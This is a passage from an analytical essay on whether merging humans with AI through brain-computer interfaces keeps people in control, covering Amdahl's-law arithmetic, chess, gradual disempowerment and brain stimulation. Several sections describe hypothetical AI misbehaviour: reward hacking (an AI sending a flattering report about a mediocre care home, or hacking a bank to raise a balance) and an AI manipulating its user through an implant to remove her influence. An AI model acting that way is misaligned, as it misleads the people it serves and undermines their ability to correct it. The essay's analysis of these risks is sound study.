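But the steering subsystem has two advantages that the woman lacks. First, it starts training the cortex before the cortex has learned any other goals. The woman gets her AI after a company has trained it, so the developers who chose its rewards have already had the role that the steering subsystem has in the brain. Second, the steering subsystem has its own senses. Visual signals go separately to the visual cortex and to a structure in the brainstem, so the subsystem can react to some dangers without relying on the cortex's interpretation. If the woman learns about the world mostly through the AI, she is in the same position as Frederick the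 Great with his officials.

An AI company could let her steer more by training the machine on signals from her brain. The machine would show her possible outcomes, the implant would detect how much she liked each one, and the machine would try to bring about the ones she liked best. Whether she would then be in charge depends on how well her reactions reflect her values.

### Genes and contraception

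Contraception is the usual counterexample to the idea that a simple process can give a clever system its goals. Natural selection has no aims, but it favours genes that make more copies of themselves. It produced brains that want sex, food, affection and status because, for most of human history, animals and people who wanted those things left more descendants. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children.

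In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem rewards sex, and people who use contraception still have sex, so contraception doesn't cheat that subsystem. It breaks the link between the sex drive and reproduction, which is what made the drive useful. People were clever enough to find a way to satisfy the drive without reproducing.

The same thing could happen to the woman. Suppose she asks her AI to find a good care home for her father, and it learns from the relief and approval that her implant detects. Finding a better home would produce those feelings, but so would a cheerful weekly report about a mediocre one. In a similar example from Byrnes, developers reward an AI for increasing a bank balance, and it does useful work until it is capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. If her values are what she would endorse after thinking it over, a machine could satisfy every signal she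 sent and still fail to serve those values, much as people who use contraceptives can satisfy their drives and leave no descendants.

Jacob Cannell disputes the lesson about evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that humans are on course to be the most successful species ever by evolution's measure. He adds that condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, and the human population grew enormously anyway. Katja Grace similarly argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* that humans are still fairly well aligned with natural selection. One reader objected that her argument suggests AI will be good at surviving, which is different from doing what people want.

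Cannell has a point. With eight billion people alive, contraception plainly hasn't been a disaster for human genes so far, though the example is often told as if it had been. But birth rates have fallen furthest in many of the countries where contraception is easiest to get, so the link between sex and children has weakened. Selection may eventually restore it, since people who want large families leave more descendants, but that takes many generations, and the contraceptive pill spread within one.

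Unlike her genes, which cannot notice contraception or object to it, the woman can visit the care home, see that it is mediocre and tell the machine that this isn't what she meant. The comparison with genes is therefore too pessimistic where she can judge the results for herself, though it may be about right where she can't.

### When the large part is cleverer and wants something else

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that merging is pointless because the biological part of such a mind would be insignificant beside the electronic part. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the biological part's small size isn't enough to show that it would be insignificant. Other objections concern the large part's goals. The blogger niplav collected several of them in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* after failing to find any clear explanation of how merging would make AI safe.

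niplav calls the comparison with the limbic system "leaky", because the limbic system doesn't behave like an optimiser that is cleverer than the cortex and has different goals, whereas an AI might. (An optimiser is a system that searches for ways to bring about some result.) Comparing the AI with the cortex instead doesn't remove the problem. The cortex is the cleverer part, but Byrnes thinks that all of a person's motivations ultimately come from the steering subsystem, so the cortex has no independent source of goals. The brain therefore shows that a small part can steer a large part whose goals it supplies. It doesn't show that a small part can steer a large part that already has other goals, and a company's AI might. Musk's best reply would be that people should build the machine part without goals of its own.

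Another objection is that merging only makes interaction faster. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and correct it, and niplav thinks an implant would let them do these things faster but do nothing new. If people don't know how to make an AI do what they want by typing, thinking at it won't help much. The objection is persuasive about finding a method, but speed can decide whether a known method works. Nobody could drive a car while seeing the road ten seconds late. niplav allows that a person with a brain-computer interface might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and catch a suspicious step. She would still have to understand the reasoning, which is hard to do quickly even with a fast connection.

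A faster connection may also help only for a while. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears when the AI becomes twice as capable. Suppose its capability doubles every year. An improvement by a factor of k then buys log₂ k years:

| Improvement in supervision | Time until the AI catches up |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year |
| 10 times | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years |

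Capability isn't a single number, and the yearly doubling is only an assumption, but the pattern holds for any steady doubling. Even an improvement of the "orders of magnitude" that Musk hopes for would help only for a limited time. The best reply is that this can be enough if people use the time to settle something important. If governments or laboratories also capped AI relative to human abilities, as OpenAI now proposes, the machine part might never catch up.

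niplav's most worrying objection is that a machine part with different goals would have a reason to remove the human's influence. As long as she can change what it does, it can't fully achieve what it is aiming for. An implant that sends signals into the brain would make this easier. People have had plenty of practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing in their evolution prepared them for manipulation through their neurons. An implant that only reads signals would avoid that particular danger, though the machine could still learn which wording makes her say yes.

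That the cortex has never got rid of the brainstem is a weak reply to this objection, because a person needs a working brainstem to breathe, whereas an AI on a server would keep running after its user died. People also weaken the steering subsystem's signals when they can, with painkillers and appetite suppressants. A better reply is that the objection applies to a maximiser, a system that pushes a single goal as far as it will go. An AI that stopped when a result was good enough, or that treated its user's corrections as part of its task, would have less reason to resist her. niplav accepts this in principle but says that nobody has worked out exactly what a non-maximising system would be.

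In the end, niplav thought slightly better of BCI research as a way to make AI safe, guessing that it was about 1.5 times as valuable as they had previously thought, but still preferred other approaches.

### Shulman's objection

The 2023 post *We have to Upgrade* argued that humans will lose control soon after AI reaches human level unless they become superintelligent too. It suggested that people could perhaps become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex". The post estimated that upgrading would take about 15 years and that people had about six years of control left, which would make the upgrade about nine years late. Musk had also stressed that the merge mustn't lag too far behind the AI. He told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities might be able to use a brain interface in eight to ten years, but at the end of 2026 Neuralink's implant is still experimental.

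Carl Shulman, who has written for years about the risks of advanced AI, expected human enhancement to keep pace with human-level AI for no more than a few weeks or months (*Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, 2023). AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same, so the combination would soon be "basically AI systems". Any benefit from enhancement would have to come from better early decisions, such as making the first powerful AI safe.

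He also thinks linking brains to AI makes little sense as a way to make AI safe. If people don't trust an AI, they shouldn't give it access to their brains. If the AI is trying to help them, it will understand them perfectly well when they speak. In an earlier remark, quoted in the discussion of niplav's essay, he called the idea superfluous because it requires an AI that already shares people's aims. Such an AI could also build the interface later if anyone still wanted one.

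This seems close to decisive against Musk's claim that merging would stop AI from turning on people. But trust comes in degrees. The woman might trust an AI with her calendar but not her savings, and a connection that only read her signals could help a fairly reliable AI follow her more closely as her views changed. The objection also doesn't rule out other reasons to merge. Someone whose AI looked after her perfectly without ever consulting her might want a closer connection to take part in the decisions. Shulman could answer that her thinking speed would limit her whatever the connection, and the estimate of 10 bits a second suggests that he is right.

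### A machine part with no goals of its own

The best defence of Musk draws on an argument that Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain in order to build AI, made about a different question. Hawkins compares the cortex to a map, which contains a lot of knowledge but has no goals. He concludes that people could copy the cortex in a machine without creating anything dangerous. Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build only a copy of the cortex. A useful AI also needs something to give it goals, and its safety depends mainly on what that something is.

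In a merged system, the human part could supply the goals. The machine part would model the world and predict the results of different actions, and the person would decide what they wanted. Since the machine part had no goals of its own, it would have no reason to resist. This arrangement would also answer much of Shulman's objection, because the machine part would have no rival aims to correct before anyone connected it to a person. niplav describes a less extreme version, in which a person with a brain-computer interface does the long-term planning and the AI handles the short-term steps.

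This is a much better argument than the one from layers, but someone would have to check that the machine had no goals. That could be about as hard as checking that it had good ones, since both require people to know what training has produced. Companies are also moving toward machines with goals. A customer who pays for an agent such as a Dot wants it to do things a map can't, such as book a flight, sometimes without being asked.

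She could give the machine a goal each time she needed something and take it away afterwards. But while the machine had that goal, it would search for ways to achieve it, and it might find the equivalent of hacking the bank. Short tasks with results she can check would limit the damage. If she had to approve every step, she would be back to reading thousands of decisions a day.

A machine without goals could also weaken her influence by accident, as the speech decoder did when it printed "better" instead of "bitter."

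## The argument that a slow human part will be dropped

A machine part with no goals of its own would have no reason to push aside the woman with thirty aids. Her employer might still do so, or she might step aside herself, if waiting for her became expensive enough. Writers on merging often mix this worry about speed with a much weaker one, that the human part will do so little of the thinking that it hardly counts.

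### A trillionth of a trillionth

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimates that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second, because it has 10¹⁵ connections between neurons and each connection carries up to ten signals a second. He expected engineers to build a handheld device that stored one bit on each atom and processed 10⁴⁰ bits a second. If someone added such a device to her brain, the biological part would do about a trillionth of a trillionth of the computing. De Garis thinks that people who oppose superhuman machines will see little difference between her and a machine built from scratch.

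Kurzweil, who favours merging, accepted a version of this argument in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (2001). Hawking had recommended connecting brains to computers so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it. Kurzweil agreed that this was desirable, but thought it would keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until about the middle of the century. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would end up "99.999…% nonbiological", which would make the biological portion "pretty trivial".

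De Garis's device doesn't exist, and even if the numbers are right, they don't show that the human part would lose control. Suppose the woman types her father's address into a self-driving car. The address carries perhaps 30 bits, and the car does trillions of calculations on the way there. If the manufacturer fits a processor that does a thousand times as many, her share of the computing falls a thousandfold, but the car still goes to whichever address she types.

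A larger machine part usually makes more choices for each instruction it gets. The car chooses only the route, but a machine that did 10²⁴ times as much thinking as its user would face countless questions she had never considered, and her few instructions might not settle them. The human's tiny share of the computing is therefore a reason to ask how those questions get answered, but we can't infer the answer from it.

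In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) reply to de Garis and Kurzweil that much depends on how people extend their brains. An extension that is built like the brain and integrated with it gradually might leave a person roughly human-like, with their original values. Connecting a brain to programs that work very differently could change how the brain works.

Kurzweil didn't think human values would end if the biological portion became trivial, either. He argued that machine intelligence would derive from human intelligence, and that people could shape it to reflect their values if they could agree on them. The point about derivation is weak, because a company also derives from its founder and may do things after her death that she would have hated. It matters more whether people can still shape the machine once it is running, and they may be too slow to do so.

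### What waiting costs

Suppose a project would take people 1,000 hours. A machine can do 99 per cent of the work a thousand times faster than people could, but a person has to do the remaining 1 per cent at normal speed. The machine's share falls from 990 hours to about one, and the person's share still takes 10, so the project takes about 11 hours, which is about 91 times faster than before. A rival that doesn't need the person finishes in one hour, which is 1,000 times faster.

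If h is the share of steps that need a person and s is how many times faster the machine is, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much the slowest part of a program limits its overall speed.

| Share of steps that need a person | Speed-up if the machine is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if the machine is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
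| 1% | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 909 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 5,000 |
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Cutting the human share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent makes the project more than five times faster, and removing the person altogether doubles the speed again. Faster machines strengthen the incentive to remove the person. With a human share of 1 per cent, buying a machine ten times as fast raises the speed-up only from 91 to 99, because the project already spends most of its time waiting for the person. Her employer would gain far more speed by keeping the old machine and removing her.

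A better implant wouldn't help much if the brain itself is the slow part, as Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second suggests. Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer uploading, which means copying a whole mind into a computer, partly because a slow biological part would hold back anyone who still had one.

The savings in hours get smaller, though. The cut from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent saves nine hours, and removing the person saves only one more. A stock trader might pay a great deal for that hour, while a couple planning a house would hardly notice it.

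The formula also assumes that the machine sits idle while it waits for a person. If it can work on other projects in the meantime, each project still finishes late, but the machine gets through as much work as it would without waiting. Each project takes one hour of machine time and ten hours of a person's time, so keeping the machine busy would take about ten people to answer its questions. The owner would then pay their wages instead of losing machine time.

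### Where the next dollar should go

Keeping a slow human part makes sense if the person contributes something the machine can't. *Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 essay presenting ideas mostly from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, divides the history of any field into three periods on this basis. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, each has strengths the other lacks, so a team of both outperforms either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative".

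Different fields go through these stages at different times, and some may never reach the last one. The essay's examples in early 2023 were high-level decisions in organisations for the human period; programming, trading and visual art for the cyborg period; and chess and go for the AI period. Programming, at least, has since moved much closer to the AI period.

A reader of the essay proposed telling the periods apart by asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. In the human period, all of it should go on human labour. In the cyborg period, the best split includes both human labour and AI, even if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, all of it should go on AI, and spending even one dollar on human labour would make the result worse.

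The same reader replied that a person can make the result worse, and that her option of approving whatever the AI suggests rules this out only in a very idealised case. Suppose her judgment is better than the AI's in one case in 1,000, but she can't tell which one. If she overrules the AI ten times and one of those happens to be the right case, she has made nine results worse to improve one. If she never overrules it, her employer is paying her for approvals that don't change the result.

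The essay argues that the cyborg period may be short but could shape much of what follows. During it, people working with AI are more powerful than ever before, and they still have a say. Once AI is clearly stronger alone, it may be too late to change course. For the woman, this means the best time to settle how her machines should treat her is while they still need her.

### Chess after the engines won

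Chess went through these stages early, and players left good records. The best programs overtook the best people in about 2005. In "freestyle" tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, players could use any help they liked, and teams of people and programs still outperformed both the strongest people and the strongest programs playing alone.

It was already hard to measure independently what the people added, because chess programs are the best available judges of a move. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used one to grade the freestyle teams' moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he points out that many teams had used earlier versions of the same program, which could have biased his results, so he repeated the study with a different program.

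Correspondence chess gives a longer record. Players have days or even weeks for a move and may use computers freely, according to The Spectator. Jon Edwards, a former correspondence world champion, recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses, and that he himself won a North American event with +9 as late as 1996. In the final of the 33rd world championship, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, 126 games were drawn and ten players shared the title. The other ten games were wins only because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died during the event, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

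Players disagree about what the human part still contributes. *Talking modern correspondence chess*, published in 2018 by the chess software company ChessBase, describes opening research as a collaboration between the player and the engine (the program that analyses positions). In a 2023 forum thread, *Can the world correspondence champion beat Stockfish*, Stephen Ham argues that chess is a draw with good play and predicts that the engine Stockfish, given 24 hours a move and no human help, would draw every game against the champion. Another participant replies by citing Edwards's view that human guidance is still the key to success.

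Readers of *Cyborg Periods* had the same argument. One had seen claims that human-computer teams were still stronger than chess engines alone, and asked for clear evidence that the human contribution had become negligible. Another guessed that extra hardware could replace the person's contribution, and that a million dollars of computing would help a team more than its best human member. If so, chess would be in the AI period by the $1,000 test.

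The draws don't settle whether human guidance helps, because every player in the final was a person with an engine. They show that no player's guidance was good enough to beat another's. A better test would match teams against engines alone, with equal time and hardware. Even that might not settle the question, because if perfect play leads to a draw and engines already play almost perfectly, even a wise person can add nothing. Organisers have noticed the problem. A forum thread from November 2025, *ICCF tries to value draws*, discusses an experimental correspondence tournament that starts from the kind of openings used in engine contests, which The Spectator describes as risky and unbalanced.

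Edwards calls correspondence chess the canary in the coal mine, and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar stress within a decade. But most of their work has no equivalent of a perfect game, so a person may have room to improve on the machine for much longer. Chess also has a fixed goal, whereas a lawyer's client may not know whether she would rather win the case or be finished with it.

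### Human-AI teams in experiments

The most-cited summary of how human-AI teams perform is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teaming up tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating things. These results are now mainly of historical interest because AI has improved so much since. If the pattern still holds, though, adding a person would make results worse on more and more tasks as AI improves.

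Newer results are mixed. Shaw and Nave's participants scored about 51 per cent overall on the reasoning puzzles when they could consult a chatbot that was right half the time. People working alone scored 46 per cent. Participants would have scored about 73 per cent if they had accepted every right answer from the chatbot and kept every right answer they would have found themselves. They achieved almost none of that possible gain over the chatbot alone, because they were poor at telling when to overrule it.

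The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed some hidden defects that the agent would have left in place. But that result comes only from tasks in which the agent had made a mistake, so it doesn't show whether the checking was worth the time across all the tasks.

The BCI copilot at UCLA is a different case because the human signal, though slow and noisy, was the only source of the goal. In a real version of the cursor task, where only the user knew which of the eight targets was correct, an AI working alone would succeed one time in eight, however capable it was.

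That is probably the best general answer to the $1,000 test. A person is harder to drop when success means whatever she wants than when everyone already agrees on what counts as success. The reader who proposed the test noticed this too, writing that even in the AI period, people who supply preferences and feedback to a well-aligned AI are a very valuable part of the system, and that it isn't clear whether to call that a cyborg period. The woman could therefore still be indispensable for telling her machines what to do, even if she were useless at every task they perform.

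### Minds that sell off their parts

Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubt that even this role would last. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines uploaded people inside a vast computer network alongside AIs. Everyone must earn a living by trading work for memory and computing time, and those who earn too little shrink, then disappear or merge with others. Moravec compares an uploaded person there to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. She is at a disadvantage because she still needs a simulated body, and needs the network to show her other programs as animals or plants and its accounts as piles of gold.

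To cut costs, she first replaces her simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret the senses with simpler programs that feel about the same. She is still slower than the AIs, so she buys programs from them to replace some of her innermost mental processes. Eventually her thinking shows no trace of her having had a body. Moravec thinks the resulting mind might be wonderfully clear, but that nobody could still call it human. He allows that a few people might survive by making "human-flavored art".

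Like the woman with thirty aids, she takes every step voluntarily, and each one is sensible given what her competitors are doing.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a similar scenario, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers. Uploaded people copy themselves, and minds can be separated into modules and connected to modules from other minds. People begin to outsource mental work they used to do themselves. They rent arithmetic for their accounts and hire a language module to put their thoughts into words. Finally they hire an executive module to scan their goals and manage their affairs to achieve them. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so everyone is under pressure to standardise. Some people prefer to do their own thinking, like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out over time.

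If the modules aren't conscious, this could end in an advanced and very rich society with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological people, but he thinks such a world would be worthless because its machines would have no experiences and no welfare that mattered.

He does not predict this outcome. He wants to weaken the confidence that evolution will keep producing things people value. He admits that the most efficient groups of modules might resemble human minds, for example if a mathematics module worked only with a language module made to fit it. But he sees no strong reason to count on that.

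The executive module's job is to serve its owner's goals. If she wants to stay conscious and enjoy her life, a module that served her well would sell the parts of her that make this possible only if she could not survive otherwise. So outsourcing would lead to Bostrom's empty society only if competition were severe enough to make people give up what they most want to keep.

Both scenarios also get much of their speed from uploading. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days, so a few people willing to outsource everything could soon outnumber everyone else. People with implants still take decades to raise a child. For them, the pressure would build more slowly and come mostly from employers and customers.

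Bostrom distinguishes between people who lose the competition by running out of resources and people who survive with an ever smaller share of them. Suppose people who insist on running their own affairs own half the world's wealth, and their wealth grows at 2 per cent a year while everyone else's grows at 10. After fifty years they are 2.7 times as rich as they were, but they own about 2 per cent of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of everything they could have done with the rest of the wealth. Many people would accept it if the 2 per cent were secure, but he doubts that they could protect it indefinitely from such powerful neighbours.

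### When society no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to today's society, without assuming uploading or a sudden AI takeover. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they cannot neglect people completely.

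AI could weaken both. A company that insists on close human oversight of its AI would lose business to companies that don't. As AI takes over the work, wages fall as a share of the economy, and people have less to spend. At the time of the paper, wages had made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

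Pressure to replace workers can build even before AI is able to do their jobs. If people expect a machine to take over radiology, fewer of them will spend ten years training as radiologists, which will strengthen the case for using the machine. This would add to any loss of skill among doctors already using AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable, perhaps on state payments or income from shares, while more and more economic activity has nothing to do with them. In their more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the world looks rich by economic measures.

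They add that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. A factory owner might be fully in charge of a merged system that follows her values and that she can correct. She would like to keep her staff, but the system correctly predicts that the factory would then close within two years, so she lets them go. The system has worked as she intended, but thousands of owners in the same position could produce a result that none of them wanted. People in general can therefore lose power even if the human part is in charge of every merged system.

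### Whether competition is fierce enough

These arguments all assume that anyone who waits for people will lose. The bottleneck arithmetic supports this only if people are the main thing slowing the work down, and often they aren't. Suppose 20 per cent of the time on a building project goes to physical processes that a machine can't speed up, such as concrete setting, while 1 per cent needs a person and the machine does the rest 1,000 times faster. The project then runs 4.7 times faster than before, compared with 5.0 times without the person. Keeping her slows the project by about 5 per cent, whereas the difference in the earlier example was elevenfold.

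Companies often survive a 5 per cent handicap, especially if customers like them or have few alternatives, but a supermarket with thin margins might not. Work done entirely on computers is closest to the worst case. Examples are software, trading and much research, including the research that makes AI better.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. That assumption may be wrong, since people who lose their jobs may stop buying things or vote for governments that halt the process. But a pause in AI progress wouldn't remove the pressure to drop the human part, because the project in the first example could still run 11 times faster without the person in it.

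Bostrom himself gives a reason to think that less efficient people might survive. People can make agreements, unlike plants that compete for the same ground. If some of the less efficient people joined the winning alliance early, and its members could bind themselves permanently, those people would be safe afterwards even though they were slower. He calls this a costly and risky route.

### Jobs kept for people by law or by choice

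Chess also shows that people can keep a role after machines surpass them. Magnus Carlsen became famous long after engines were stronger than any human player, because spectators want to watch people play. The same engines are available for ordinary tournaments, which ban them, and for correspondence chess, which allows them, so players still do the thinking where the rules require it.

The ban works partly because it applies to everyone in the tournament. A country that required human judges or human fund managers could enforce the rule at home, but it might lose business or military power to countries that didn't. Bostrom expects any local power that protects less productive ways of living to fall behind in the long run, so he thinks only worldwide coordination would be enough. His view seems about right for weapons but too strong for courts, which compete very little with courts abroad.

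A law can also preserve a person's job without preserving her control. If the law requires her to approve each decision, approval takes ten hours when she studies the case and two seconds when she just clicks a button. Every employer has a reason to prefer the click, which leaves her able to block any decision but unable to tell which ones she should block.

Customers may also be unable to pay for the human work they prefer. If most people's income comes from wages and AI takes over most of the work, fewer of them will be able to pay extra for a human teacher or violinist, though people who own shares in the AI companies still could. Even then, demand would mostly preserve performances and companionship, and playing the violin for a living does not give someone influence over the machines.

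### Whether setting goals slows a machine down

The case for dropping people is weakest when they only set goals, since a goal can last much longer than the work it governs. Suppose the woman spends ten hours explaining what she wants, and her machine then uses the explanation for 100 projects of one hour each. The total is 110 hours instead of 100. A rival with no human part is only 10 per cent faster, and it needs goals too. If its owner supplies them, he also has to spend time explaining them.

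But being in charge also requires her to notice and correct mistakes. She can do much of this without making the machine wait, by checking finished projects while it works on others, but the machine can get far ahead of her. At 1,000 times human speed, it does about six months of full-time office work every hour. If she finds a misunderstanding after an hour's lunch, she may have to throw away six months of work. For a set of drawings this hardly matters, because the machine can redo them by mid-afternoon.

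It matters if the machine has spent the hour signing contracts or treating patients. The machine would have to stop and wait for her before any step that nobody can undo, and whenever it met an important question on which she had no settled view. Most projects probably contain few such steps, but a rival that didn't wait would gain the most time at them.

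## How merging could change the values that are meant to steer

Suppose nobody drops the human part, and the woman with thirty aids is in charge by the working definition. That definition takes her values as given. If the machine part has been changing those values all along, her corrections only bring it closer to values it produced in her.

Conversation can do this too, as when people pick up beliefs from a chatbot, but she can reread a conversation and dispute what was said. A device that acts directly on her brain may change her without presenting any claim she could dispute. Doctors have about thirty years' experience with such devices.

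### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes, usually two, deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery below the collarbone. A clinician can adjust the strength, frequency and length of the electrical pulses by remote control, or switch them off. Beudel, Oterdoom and colleagues explain in *Diepe hersenstimulatie voor bewegingsstoornissen* that rapid pulses can suppress disordered brain activity. Doctors use DBS mostly for severe movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, often with dramatic results.

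Ordinary deep brain stimulation (DBS) runs at the clinician's settings until someone changes them. The adaptive form also records brain activity and adjusts its pulses in response. Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression* describes an experimental device that interrupts brain activity linked to one woman's low mood. She was delighted with it. But a device like this responds to a pattern its designers have marked as the problem, and low mood is sometimes appropriate. If a patient's brother died and her grief produced the same pattern, the device might cut the grief short, although she had never decided that it should.

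Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, point out that stimulation bypasses the senses, so people have much less control over it than over what they see or hear. An adaptive device may run with no user control. They also say the long-term mental effects of stimulating people who have no medical need for it are largely unknown. They want a ban on selling implants for non-medical use until researchers understand the effects better.

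A patient may be unable to tell feelings produced by brain stimulation from her own. Gilbert, in *The psychological impacts of implantable brain-computer interfaces on human agency and autonomy*, quotes a 1999 report of a woman who began to cry during stimulation, while still alert, and spoke of guilt and hopelessness. When the doctors asked whether she was in pain, she said no, she was fed up with life. She gave a judgment about her life, with reasons, rather than reporting a strange sensation. If the stimulation had only made her slightly more cautious or fonder of her doctor, she would presumably have found reasons for that too, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

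### The patient who chose mania

In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease (retold in Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017). As his illness progressed, the range between too little stimulation and too much narrowed until no setting in between worked. With the stimulation on, he could move acceptably and manage everyday tasks, but he was manic and would have to live on a psychiatric ward. With it off, his mind was clear, but he was bedridden and would have to live in a nursing home.

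When the stimulation was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide whether to have it on. In that state he chose to have it on and, as he wished, was admitted to a psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

It seems right that they asked him with the stimulation off, since the mania was part of what he had to decide about. He also knew both states from experience. But the Dutch patient, oddly, used his clear-headed judgment to put a less clear-headed version of himself in charge of his days. Ulysses does the opposite in the *Odyssey* when he has his sailors tie him to the mast so that his clear-headed judgment will win when the Sirens sing.

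It is hard to say whether he himself was still in charge. He was living by a choice he had made competently, but while manic he would have had trouble noticing if things were no longer going as he had wanted. He could correct the arrangement only through his doctors, who could have switched off the stimulation and asked him again.

### How often people change

*The Psychiatric and Neuropsychiatric Symptoms After Subthalamic Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* lists mania, impulsivity, depression and apathy among the problems that may follow stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 article in *The New Yorker*, describes a French study from 2006 in which 65 per cent of patients had been through a breakdown in their marriage or relationship two years after the operation, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers.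 One patient said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. Yet the patients were no more anxious or depressed than before, and their intellect was unchanged.

These figures don't show that the current changed anyone's values. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert, who has interviewed many people with implants, suspects that some of them had built their identities and marriages around being ill. A man who no longer needs nursing may find that he and his wife have little else in common. If so, the implant changed his circumstances, and his priorities changed as they might after any recovery. Some of the couples would probably have separated anyway.

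Other evidence is more reassuring. *Older Candidates for Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Cozac, 2016) reports that serious psychiatric complications were more frequent in older patients but temporary, and that the benefits clearly outweighed them. Nobody has firmly established how often such complications occur, and doctors are more likely to publish dramatic cases than routine ones.

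Lasting changes of character therefore seem to be uncommon. But researchers have mostly looked for illness, and caring a little less about honesty isn't an illness. Bublitz and colleagues say that finding subtle effects on thought and feeling would take broader studies than clinical trials usually include.

### An implant that only gave warnings

A device can also change people without stimulating their brains. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen Australians who had received an experimental implant that predicted epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity but sent nothing into it, and software fitted to each patient looked for the patterns that came before a seizure. A hand-held unit then lit up or beeped so that the patient could take medicine or get somewhere safe.

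Four of the six said it gave them more confidence or control. A fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The sixth had never really thought of herself as epileptic. She found the unit "always beeping and always red", felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and became depressed.

One of the four who benefited went much further than the others and said of the device, "it was me, it became me". For most of them, according to Gilbert and colleagues, the implant changed how much control they felt they had over daily life rather than who they were. Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction is. In an earlier study of 17 people with DBS, however, Gilbert found that those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery also felt most estranged from themselves after it, so some of the change seems to depend on the person's state before surgery.

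The woman who said the device became her was Rita Leggett, whom *The New Yorker* later profiled. By the time she got the implant at 49, seizures had broken her jaw and erased many of her memories. When the warning light came on, she took medication early enough to prevent the seizure. She could bathe and bake safely, and she said she could make decisions without worrying about what might happen. The device gave her accurate information, and she used it to do things she already wanted to do.

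Gilbert and colleagues are more cautious. They take Leggett's remark that nothing could stop her as a possible sign that she misjudged her abilities, and they note that people can become estranged from themselves without noticing. Both points are fair, but Leggett had some reason to feel capable, because she could safely take a bath after decades of unpredictable seizures.

In 2013 the company behind the device ran out of money, and surgeons had to remove the implant. Leggett felt she had left part of herself behind. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which follows one participant in the seizure trial over six years, reports lasting trauma after the removal. Hannah Galvin, another participant, hated her device and was enormously relieved to lose it. The device had been correctly detecting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that neither she nor her doctors had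 known about.

Feeling merged with a device therefore doesn't reliably show whether the device has changed a person's values. Leggett felt that her device had become her, though it only gave her warnings. The woman in the 1999 report seems to have felt simply that life was hopeless. Some people don't feel merged with their device. Neil, a user interviewed for *What is it like to use a BCI?*, said it usually felt as if he was using a tool.

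### How an exocortex would join the brain

An exocortex would be far more closely integrated than any of these devices. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) draws on a theory of attention called biased competition to suggest how it might work.

Suppose someone sees a dark shape by the road at dusk that could be a dog or a bush. Her visual cortex gives some support to both. Another region has picked up what may be panting, and it passes support for "dog" to the visual cortex. The dog interpretation gets stronger and the bush interpretation weaker, until regions all over the cortex represent a dog, and she sees one without being aware of any competition. On this theory, each region works mainly from its own inputs, but when those are ambiguous, the interpretation with more support from other regions wins.

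Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex would become part of the mind if it followed the same rules as the brain and had enough connections for either side to decisively influence the other. They guess that this would take at least millions of connections, far more than today's implants have electrodes. By comparison, 200 to 250 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. The brain and exocortex would also have to learn to interpret each other's signals, which would probably take months or years.

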